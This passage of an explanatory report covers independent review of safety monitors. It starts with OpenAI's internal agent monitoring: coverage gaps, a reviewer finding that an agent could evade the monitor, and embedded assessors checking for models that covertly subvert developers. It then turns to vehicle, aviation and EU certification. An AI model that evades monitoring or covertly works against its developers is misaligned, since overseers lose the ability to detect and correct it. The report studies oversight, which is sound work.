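According to CNA, the researchers estimated that 75–94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only GPT-5.5 and models at least as capable. The remaining 6–25% was outside the monitor's reach. In the earlier example of an offline pipeline, 76% of attacks in monitored activity reached a reviewer, who escalated 85% of those. If 75–94% of traffic were monitored and attacks were spread evenly over all traffic, that pipeline would escalate 48–61% of all attacks. The share actually monitored could be lower, because eligible traffic is not necessarily monitored.

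The researchers also found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. They showed that an agent could evade the monitor, but not that any agent had done so. They did not set out to measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in the activity it sees.

OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The review covered the system as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system at the time. OpenAI now says it monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent, Codex. If so, the 75–94% estimate is out of date, but no outside estimate has replaced it.

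A similar gap arose with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the model's safeguards after OpenAI said it had addressed a problem. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity attacks.

Publication was the least independent part of the review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expect more transparency in future ones. They also said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI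 monitoring system*. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a monitor's weaknesses could help someone exploit them. But a public summary could still include how many weaknesses the researchers found, how serious they were and whether anyone had checked the repairs, without explaining how to exploit them.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi quotes the terms:

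- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
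- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

METR's work could produce an independent estimate of how much a monitor misses. If METR found 40 failures by its own methods and the monitor had flagged 30 of them, the monitor's detection rate would be about 75% for the kinds of failure METR's methods can find. It would probably be lower for failures that are hard for anyone to spot. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the monitoring system but have not yet settled its scope.

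Critics say the access falls well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and is one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues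 that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they learn informally.

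These limits matter more for some claims than for others. Assessors who have a run's complete records can look for missed failures without interviewing anyone. Checking that every internal agent is monitored is harder, because the records a company selects will not include an agent that its own staff have overlooked, though an employee's chance remark might reveal it.

Publication terms differ between projects. METR (2026) disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies and states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

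| Project | Developer's control over the text | What the assessor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI reviews and approves the post | That approval was required |
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Companies can have information redacted | Whether redactions affected the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood, monitoring review | Summary only, with redactions by OpenAI | Cannot independently disclose redactions |
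| Apollo, OpenAI pilot | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then at least know that the evidence has a gap.

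### Apollo's claims about monitoring

Agreeing beforehand on the claims an assessment must test can help keep it from drifting towards whatever the developer finds convenient. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes this design, in which assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies it to monitors of internal agents and proposes six claims. The first three are that monitors cover all internal deployments, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, and that the monitors are trusted.

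The claims about coverage, detection and trust each require different evidence. A single unmonitored agent disproves the coverage claim, and by METR and Redwood's estimate, OpenAI could not accurately have made that claim in July. The detection claim is statistical, so assessors need to test the monitor on many realistic attacks that the developer did not choose. To support a miss rate below 1%, the monitor must catch about 300 attacks without a miss. Trust is a separate claim partly because developers often build monitors from their own models, so a monitor might share the faults of the agent it watches.

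The proposal covers whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. It leaves out sandboxes and interventions that block an action. Even if all six claims held, the monitor might detect an attack only after the damage was done.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI tests four other claims, set out in its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). The first three are about the model: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, and that the model never attempted it in internal use. The fourth, that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, comes closest to a claim about a monitor. The pilot could therefore support all four claims without showing what share of agents OpenAI monitors.

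GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments explicitly cover internal agent monitoring, along with agents' permissions and model alignment. It also calls for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A four-month pilot can examine the monitor in use at the time, but the company may replace the monitor or the agents soon afterwards.

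### Which assessments would reach a monitor?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, divides third-party assessments into three types by purpose. Confirmation checks the developer's own work, robustness assessments test the same safety claims by different methods, and supplementation gives the developer additional expertise or staff. The Forum's report covers tests of safeguards as well as models, so each type of assessment could be applied to a monitor.

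| Type of assessment | What it could establish about a monitor | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: repeating tests | Whether the reported error rates are reproducible | Test cases and method |
| Confirmation: reviewing the method | Whether the constructed attacks resemble real ones | The running of the test |
| Confirmation: reviewing the whole argument | Whether the results support the safety claim | The documents that assessors see |
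| Robustness: open-ended or adversarial testing | Misses and weaknesses that the developer's tests did not reveal | Access and time |
| Supplementation | Results in fields where the developer lacks expertise | Usually scope and use of the results |

The METR and Redwood review was closest to a robustness assessment, because the researchers looked for ways around the monitor instead of checking OpenAI's figures. The Forum acknowledges that a document review shows a system's intended design, which may differ from how the system works in practice. Reviewers who only read documents might confirm that a company's policy requires monitoring for every agent without discovering that up to a quarter of the traffic is ineligible for it.

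The developer decides whether to commission any of these assessments for its monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. NPR reported around the end of September 2026 that no such law existed, and that the EU's AI Act recommends but does not require outside evaluators for large developers.

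Audit requirements, such as those in Illinois SB 315, do not necessarily require anyone to test a monitor. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety plan will examine a monitor only if the plan relies on one. Even then, the auditor might confirm that the monitor was running without measuring what it misses. A law about auditors, such as California's, can strengthen their personal and financial independence, but the audit will cover a monitor only if that law or another rule requires it. To produce an independent miss rate, a law would have to require testing the monitor on attacks that the developer did not choose, and give the auditor enough access to find activity that never reaches the monitor.

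## What does certification require beyond tests on datasets and simulators?

Audit laws for AI companies don't necessarily cover the companies' monitors, but cars and aircraft have gone through formal safety approval for decades. Car and aircraft regulators treat test results as only part of the evidence, and also ask how the engineers identified the hazards, what happens when part of the monitor breaks, and who will find out if it fails in service.

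### Approval, conformity and a developer's claim

In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a new car meets the federal safety standards, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can test the car later and order a recall. Aviation authorities in both places approve an aircraft's design before it enters service. These legal approvals cover the whole vehicle or aircraft, so a braking monitor gets approval only as part of its car.

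ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. A private testing firm may certify that a braking monitor meets ISO 26262, but this doesn't allow anyone to sell the car. Suppliers often develop a component before they know which car will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier has to state its assumptions about the car, such as the strength of the brakes, and the carmaker has to check that they hold. The CARLA results of Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the supplier should also state which version of the controller the monitor watches.

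A developer's own claim has neither kind of backing. No authorised body has decided that the evidence is sufficient, even if the tests behind it are better than those behind some certificates.

### What the road-vehicle standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers first analyze the vehicle's hazards and set a safety goal for each one. They derive requirements from the goals and link each requirement to the design and to a test, so that an assessor can trace it in both directions. For the braking monitor, one hazard is a collision because the monitor fails to raise an alarm, and another is a rear-end collision because it brakes needlessly. The hazard analysis therefore gives engineers a reason to limit both error rates, which a benchmark score alone does not.

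This process adds most to ordinary testing in its handling of faults. If the lidar freezes and repeats its last measurement, the braking monitor calculates a closing speed of zero and does not trigger while the car drives into the obstacle. A test on recorded data from a working lidar would not reveal this. The engineers need a separate check, such as a counter that must increase with every new measurement, and a safe response when the check fails. For the highest integrity level, ASIL D, the usual target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is fewer than one in 100 million hours. Engineers calculate the expected rate from the failure rates of the parts, because no test could last long enough to measure it.

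ISO 26262 also allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. In one permitted division, a simple monitor must meet the full ASIL D requirement, and the complex controller needs only ordinary quality management. This is attractive to a company that cannot bring a neural network up to ASIL D. But the monitor then has to achieve the safety goal on its own, and a shared sensor can undermine the two elements' independence.

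A monitor can also fail when nothing is broken. For example, a working lidar may register spray from a lorry as a solid obstacle. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards like this. Engineers search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, and classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design or narrowing its use, then look for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Simulation and public datasets help with this search, but a scenario that nobody thought to simulate stays unknown until someone encounters it on the road.

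ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components in vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", requires less consensus than a full ISO standard. Under its guidance on data, engineers should specify, build, check and maintain their datasets. For a learned camera monitor, they would have to justify the share of night images and explain how they dealt with labelling errors. They could not justify using a public dataset merely by saying that other researchers use it. The lidar rule has no training data, so most of this guidance would apply to the controller it monitors rather than to the rule itself.

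UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product. It lists subjects the case has to address but doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a pass mark for driving. It also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds in service. For example, if the case claims that the monitor rarely brakes needlessly, somebody has to count how often it does after release.

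None of the four documents sets a maximum miss rate for a monitor, so a company can follow all four and still choose a limit that a regulator finds too high.

### Approval of automated vehicles

The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated driving systems since 2022. They combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with tests on tracks and public roads. They allow virtual tests if the manufacturer shows that its simulation is credible, and they require reports from vehicles in service.

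UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. The rules come in two texts because countries certify vehicles differently. A UN Regulation, number 185 according to the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

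According to the summary of the UNECE document, the proposal for the second text requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety management system, a safety case for the whole driving task, and monitoring and reporting after deployment. Session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) report that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

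A manufacturer can't get a braking monitor approved just by passing a fixed set of simulated scenarios. It also has to explain why those scenarios are the right ones and how other tests support the result. This makes it harder to tune a product to the test but leaves more to the approving authority's judgement, so two authorities might accept different evidence for the same monitor.

The drafting group has tried to reduce this risk with a guidance document on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide. The document was still a draft when the new rules were adopted, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for review in September 2026. According to the session notes, Switzerland also asked about the competencies that the draft Regulation requires of approval authorities, and the United Kingdom's representative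 answered that the requirement applies only to the authority that grants an approval. A country that recognises the approval would therefore depend on another country's reading of the safety case.

The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* its advocacy director called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. The same seems true for monitors, since nobody has yet seen how authorities judge a safety case that depends heavily on one.

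### Aircraft

ASTM F3269, an aviation standard written specifically for runtime monitors, describes how to keep an aircraft within safe limits when one of its functions is too complex to assure by conventional means. A safety monitor tracks the complex function, and a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function if the aircraft approaches a limit. The Collins taxiing demonstration had much the same structure, with conventional monitors around a neural network.

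Under ASTM F3269, engineers don't have to show that the complex function is always right, only that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function are dependable, and that the recovery works from every state in which the switch may occur. For the taxiing aircraft, this means showing that it can still stop on the runway when the monitor triggers the switch. An aviation authority still has to accept conformity to the standard as a suitable way of meeting the legal requirements for that aircraft.

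Existing software standards are poorly suited to a monitor that is itself a neural network, because engineers must trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can trace an individual weight that way. Two organisations that write aviation standards, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been working since 2019 on a replacement process, in a document named both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and in the same month SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still lists ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's page for the working group gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting document and for an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

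The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also been preparing rules. Its concept papers give technical guidance to companies that want approval for learned components. The first two issues covered AI that assists people and AI that works with them. The third (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments were open until 12 August 2026. EASA explains that a separate notice of proposed amendment would turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second notice, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

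For a conference in September 2026, EASA still described the first notice and the third concept paper as proposals. A company seeking approval for a learned monitor would therefore probably have to agree on special requirements with the authority, case by case. A conventional monitor around a learned function is easier to certify because engineers can apply established standards to the part that the safety claim depends on.

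### When a monitor is a safety component under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can fall into this category if it is a safety component of a regulated product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

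Most monitors of physical systems meet the first condition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the amendment, list safety functions that include detecting dangerous situations, triggering a safe stop and supervising another system that performs a safety function. The draft also treats false negatives, false positives, delays and drift as possible failures. A provider therefore can't dismiss needless braking as an inconvenience if it could cause a collision.

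A monitor that is a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires third-party conformity assessment for the product because of a health or safety risk. The monitor must also be an AI system. The Act's definition excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so the lidar braking rule probably doesn't qualify, although the vehicle rules still apply.

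The table applies these conditions to six monitors. Actual classification would depend on the product and its intended purpose.

| Monitor | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Hand-written lidar braking rule in a car | Probably not an AI system, so vehicle law alone applies |
| Learned camera monitor in an automated car | High-risk if the conditions are met, but most duties have to come through vehicle law |
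| Learned vision system that stops a robot when a person comes close | High-risk if the conditions are met, with duties to come through machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Learned gas monitor that shuts down equipment in an explosive atmosphere | High-risk if the conditions are met, with duties directly under the Act from 2 August 2028 |
| Learned safety monitor in the operation of an electricity grid | May be high-risk under a separate list of uses, from 2 December 2027 |
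| Guardrail classifier for a general chatbot | Usually not high-risk as a safety component |

Vehicles and aircraft fall under Section B of Annex I, so only a few articles of the Act apply to them directly. The other requirements have to come through each sector's own laws, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications. The July amendment also moved machinery into Section B.

Where the Act's duties apply directly, they require more than a benchmark result. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and run a quality management system. Datasets have to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The provider has to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. After release, the provider has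 to collect evidence from use and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so the provider has to justify one.

These duties will take effect later than lawmakers first planned. The general start date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components of Annex I products.

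A monitor classed as high-risk could still reach the market lawfully without being tested by anyone outside the company that makes it. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards, which are European standards with legal recognition. The amended Act still allows this, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

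### Changes after approval

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can have some planned changes assessed at the start. For example, it might define a range of allowed thresholds and show that both error rates stay within their limits across that range.

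The transitional rule is weaker. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Union added this clarification to give providers time to adapt, but it also gives them a reason to leave old monitors unchanged.

Suppose a company sells a gas monitor for explosive atmospheres before August 2028, and another company later retrains the plant controller that the monitor watches. The monitor's design hasn't changed, so on a narrow reading the transitional rule would still protect it. But the monitor's coverage may have fallen, as it did when the driving controller was retrained, and an assessor who looks only at changes to the monitor would miss this.

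Vehicle rules come closer to this because approval covers the whole vehicle type. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates and work out whether an update affects an approved system. Under such a process, a new controller would at least prompt someone to ask whether the braking monitor's evidence still applies.

### Monitors of language models

No certification scheme appears to attest to the error rates of a language-model monitor. Several similar schemes certify something else. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a company can be certified without anyone having measured its guardrail's performance. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents launched in 2025, includes technical testing, but its certificate covers the agent and its controls together. MLCommons grades whole chatbots, and its grades are benchmark results, not legal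 approvals.

EU law mentions guardrails in one narrow context. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits certain AI systems that can foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material and lack adequate safeguards. The amending regulation lists runtime prompt guardrails and content classifiers among the measures a provider could use. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers therefore have a legal reason to measure a guardrail's misses, including under foreseeable attempts to get around it. But the regulation sets no numerical limit and creates no certificate for the guardrail.

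The amendment also introduces codes for the technologies that a notified body (an organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments) is competent to assess. One code covers generative AI, and another, for emerging technologies, includes agentic AI. These codes could help an authority find a body with the right expertise, but most chatbots and coding agents don't currently need assessment by a notified body, and the codes don't specify how to test a system.

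A future certification scheme would be harder to design for guardrails than for braking monitors. A carmaker can freeze the controller and the monitor for a model year, but a guardrail's provider may change its instructions at any time, and the customer may connect it to a different language model just as quickly. Any certificate would need to specify the versions of the instructions and the language model and lapse when either changes, or else require frequent retesting.

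### Shadow operation

In shadow operation on the road, engineers install the monitor on ordinary vehicles without connecting it to the brakes, and record every alarm with several seconds of data before and after it. Reviewers then decide which alarms were justified.

Suppose 20 cars drive ten hours a day for 30 days, or 6,000 hours in total, and the monitor raises six false alarms, or one per 1,000 hours. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no more than about two per 1,000 hours, if the alarms are independent and future driving resembles the trial. A month in one city doesn't represent driving in other seasons, so the claim should name the season.

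Misses are harder to count because the monitor leaves no record of them. Reviewers can look for other signs of danger, such as hard braking by the driver, a sudden swerve or an obstacle that came within the minimum safe distance. If these signs reveal 12 hazards and the monitor flagged all 12, its miss rate could still be as high as 22%. The rate could be even higher for hazards that left no sign in the recordings. Shadow operation is therefore much better for measuring false alarms than for measuring misses.

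Shadow operation also can't show how people react to a monitor's interventions. In 6,000 hours with the monitor disconnected from the brakes, no following driver has to respond to a sudden stop it causes. For software agents, a classifier in shadow operation could score live tool calls while people continue to approve or reject them, but this would not show how the agent behaves after the classifier denies a call.

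### Limited release

A limited release tests the reaction and can reveal a lot, but it puts the people involved at some risk. In October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta software to drivers in an early-access programme. Within hours, drivers reported false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. In its recall report to NHTSA, Tesla traced the problem to a communication fault between two onboard chips, which could make the software miscalculate the speed of nearby vehicles.

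The recall covered 11,704 vehicles. Tesla withdrew the release. Less than a week after the release began, the company reported that all but 17 vehicles had corrected software. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tests on recorded data can miss hardware faults. A car with a sound braking rule and clear camera images could still brake for no reason if its chips lost contact with each other. An offline test on a workstation doesn't include those chips. Even a closed-loop simulation would reveal the fault only if it ran on the same hardware, under the condition that caused the fault.

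The absence of known crashes doesn't rule out a substantial crash risk. Treating each vehicle as one independent case, and assuming Tesla would have learned of any crash, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about one crash per 3,900 vehicles. If Tesla had sent the same release to a million cars for the same time, a crash rate at that bound would have meant about 256 crashes. The small release was useful because Tesla found the fault early and could withdraw the software quickly. A company that couldn't do both would expose its first customers to risk for much less benefit.

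### Indicators in service

After a wider release, engineers can check whether the claims in the safety case remain true. Suppose 500 cars each drive eight hours a week, and the safety case sets a limit of two needless brakings per 1,000 hours. At that limit, the fleet would average eight a week. Engineers could investigate any week with 15 or more. If the true rate is at the limit, this would happen by chance about once a year. If a software update doubled that rate, they would have about a 63% chance of noticing in the first week and about 86% within two weeks.

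At an average of 25 km/h, the same fleet would also cover 100,000 km a week. With one real hazard every 10,000 km, it would meet about 300 in 30 weeks, enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% if the monitor misses none. No affordable trial before release would include as many real hazards, but if the true miss rate were 1%, the monitor would miss about three of them during those 30 weeks. Regulators who allow a release on the promise of later evidence have to decide whether those misses are acceptable, and the safety case should state in advance what result would end the release.

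Reporting rules matter because an indicator depends on somebody recording the event. Drivers will probably complain about needless braking but are less likely to report a hazard that the monitor missed if no collision followed. A fleet operator that relies on complaints will therefore find far more false alarms than misses.

### One braking monitor, stage by stage

The table uses invented results to illustrate all five kinds of evidence for the braking monitor from the earlier examples. Release 2.1 of the monitor runs with build 40 of the controller and a threshold of 0.5. Every bound has 95% confidence.

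| Evidence | Strongest justified statement | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Dataset tests:** no misses in 300 independent recorded hazards and no alarms in 3,000 harmless encounters | On encounters like those recorded, the monitor misses at most 1% of hazards and raises an alarm in at most 0.1% of harmless encounters | Whether braking would prevent a crash |
| **Simulation:** the monitor prevents 294 of 300 crashes that build 40 would otherwise have | In the simulated scenarios, at up to 50 km/h, the monitor prevents at least 96% of build 40's crashes | Whether real sensors and brakes behave the same way |
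| **Physical trials:** engineers draw 60 of those 300 scenarios at random from the ones above 34 km/h and restage them on a dry track, with no collisions | On a dry surface at 34–50 km/h, the installed monitor prevents at least 95% of the crashes in these scenarios | False alarms in ordinary traffic, and hazards outside the scenarios |
| **Shadow operation:** six false alarms in 6,000 hours, and 12 known hazards, all flagged | In that city and season, the monitor would brake needlessly at most twice per 1,000 hours | How other drivers react, and a miss rate that could still be 22% in live traffic |
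| **Certification:** an authority approves the vehicle type with these versions | An authorised body has decided that the vehicle type meets the applicable requirements in its stated operational domain | Performance after a change to the vehicle, its software or its use |

The physical trials narrow the claim because the worst-case braking analysis found that the car could stop in time only above about 34 km/h. Engineers might lower the threshold so that the monitor brakes earlier at low speed, but this would create a different monitor with a new false-alarm rate. The results in the first four rows would not apply to it without further tests or a convincing argument.

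Certification doesn't raise any of the percentages. An authority may accept the 95% figure if other protections cover the remaining crashes, or refuse approval if they don't. If the safety case needs all five bounds in the statements to be correct, the confidence that they all are could be as low as 75%, since each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The manufacturer would have to collect more data for each bound to reach 95% confidence in the whole set.
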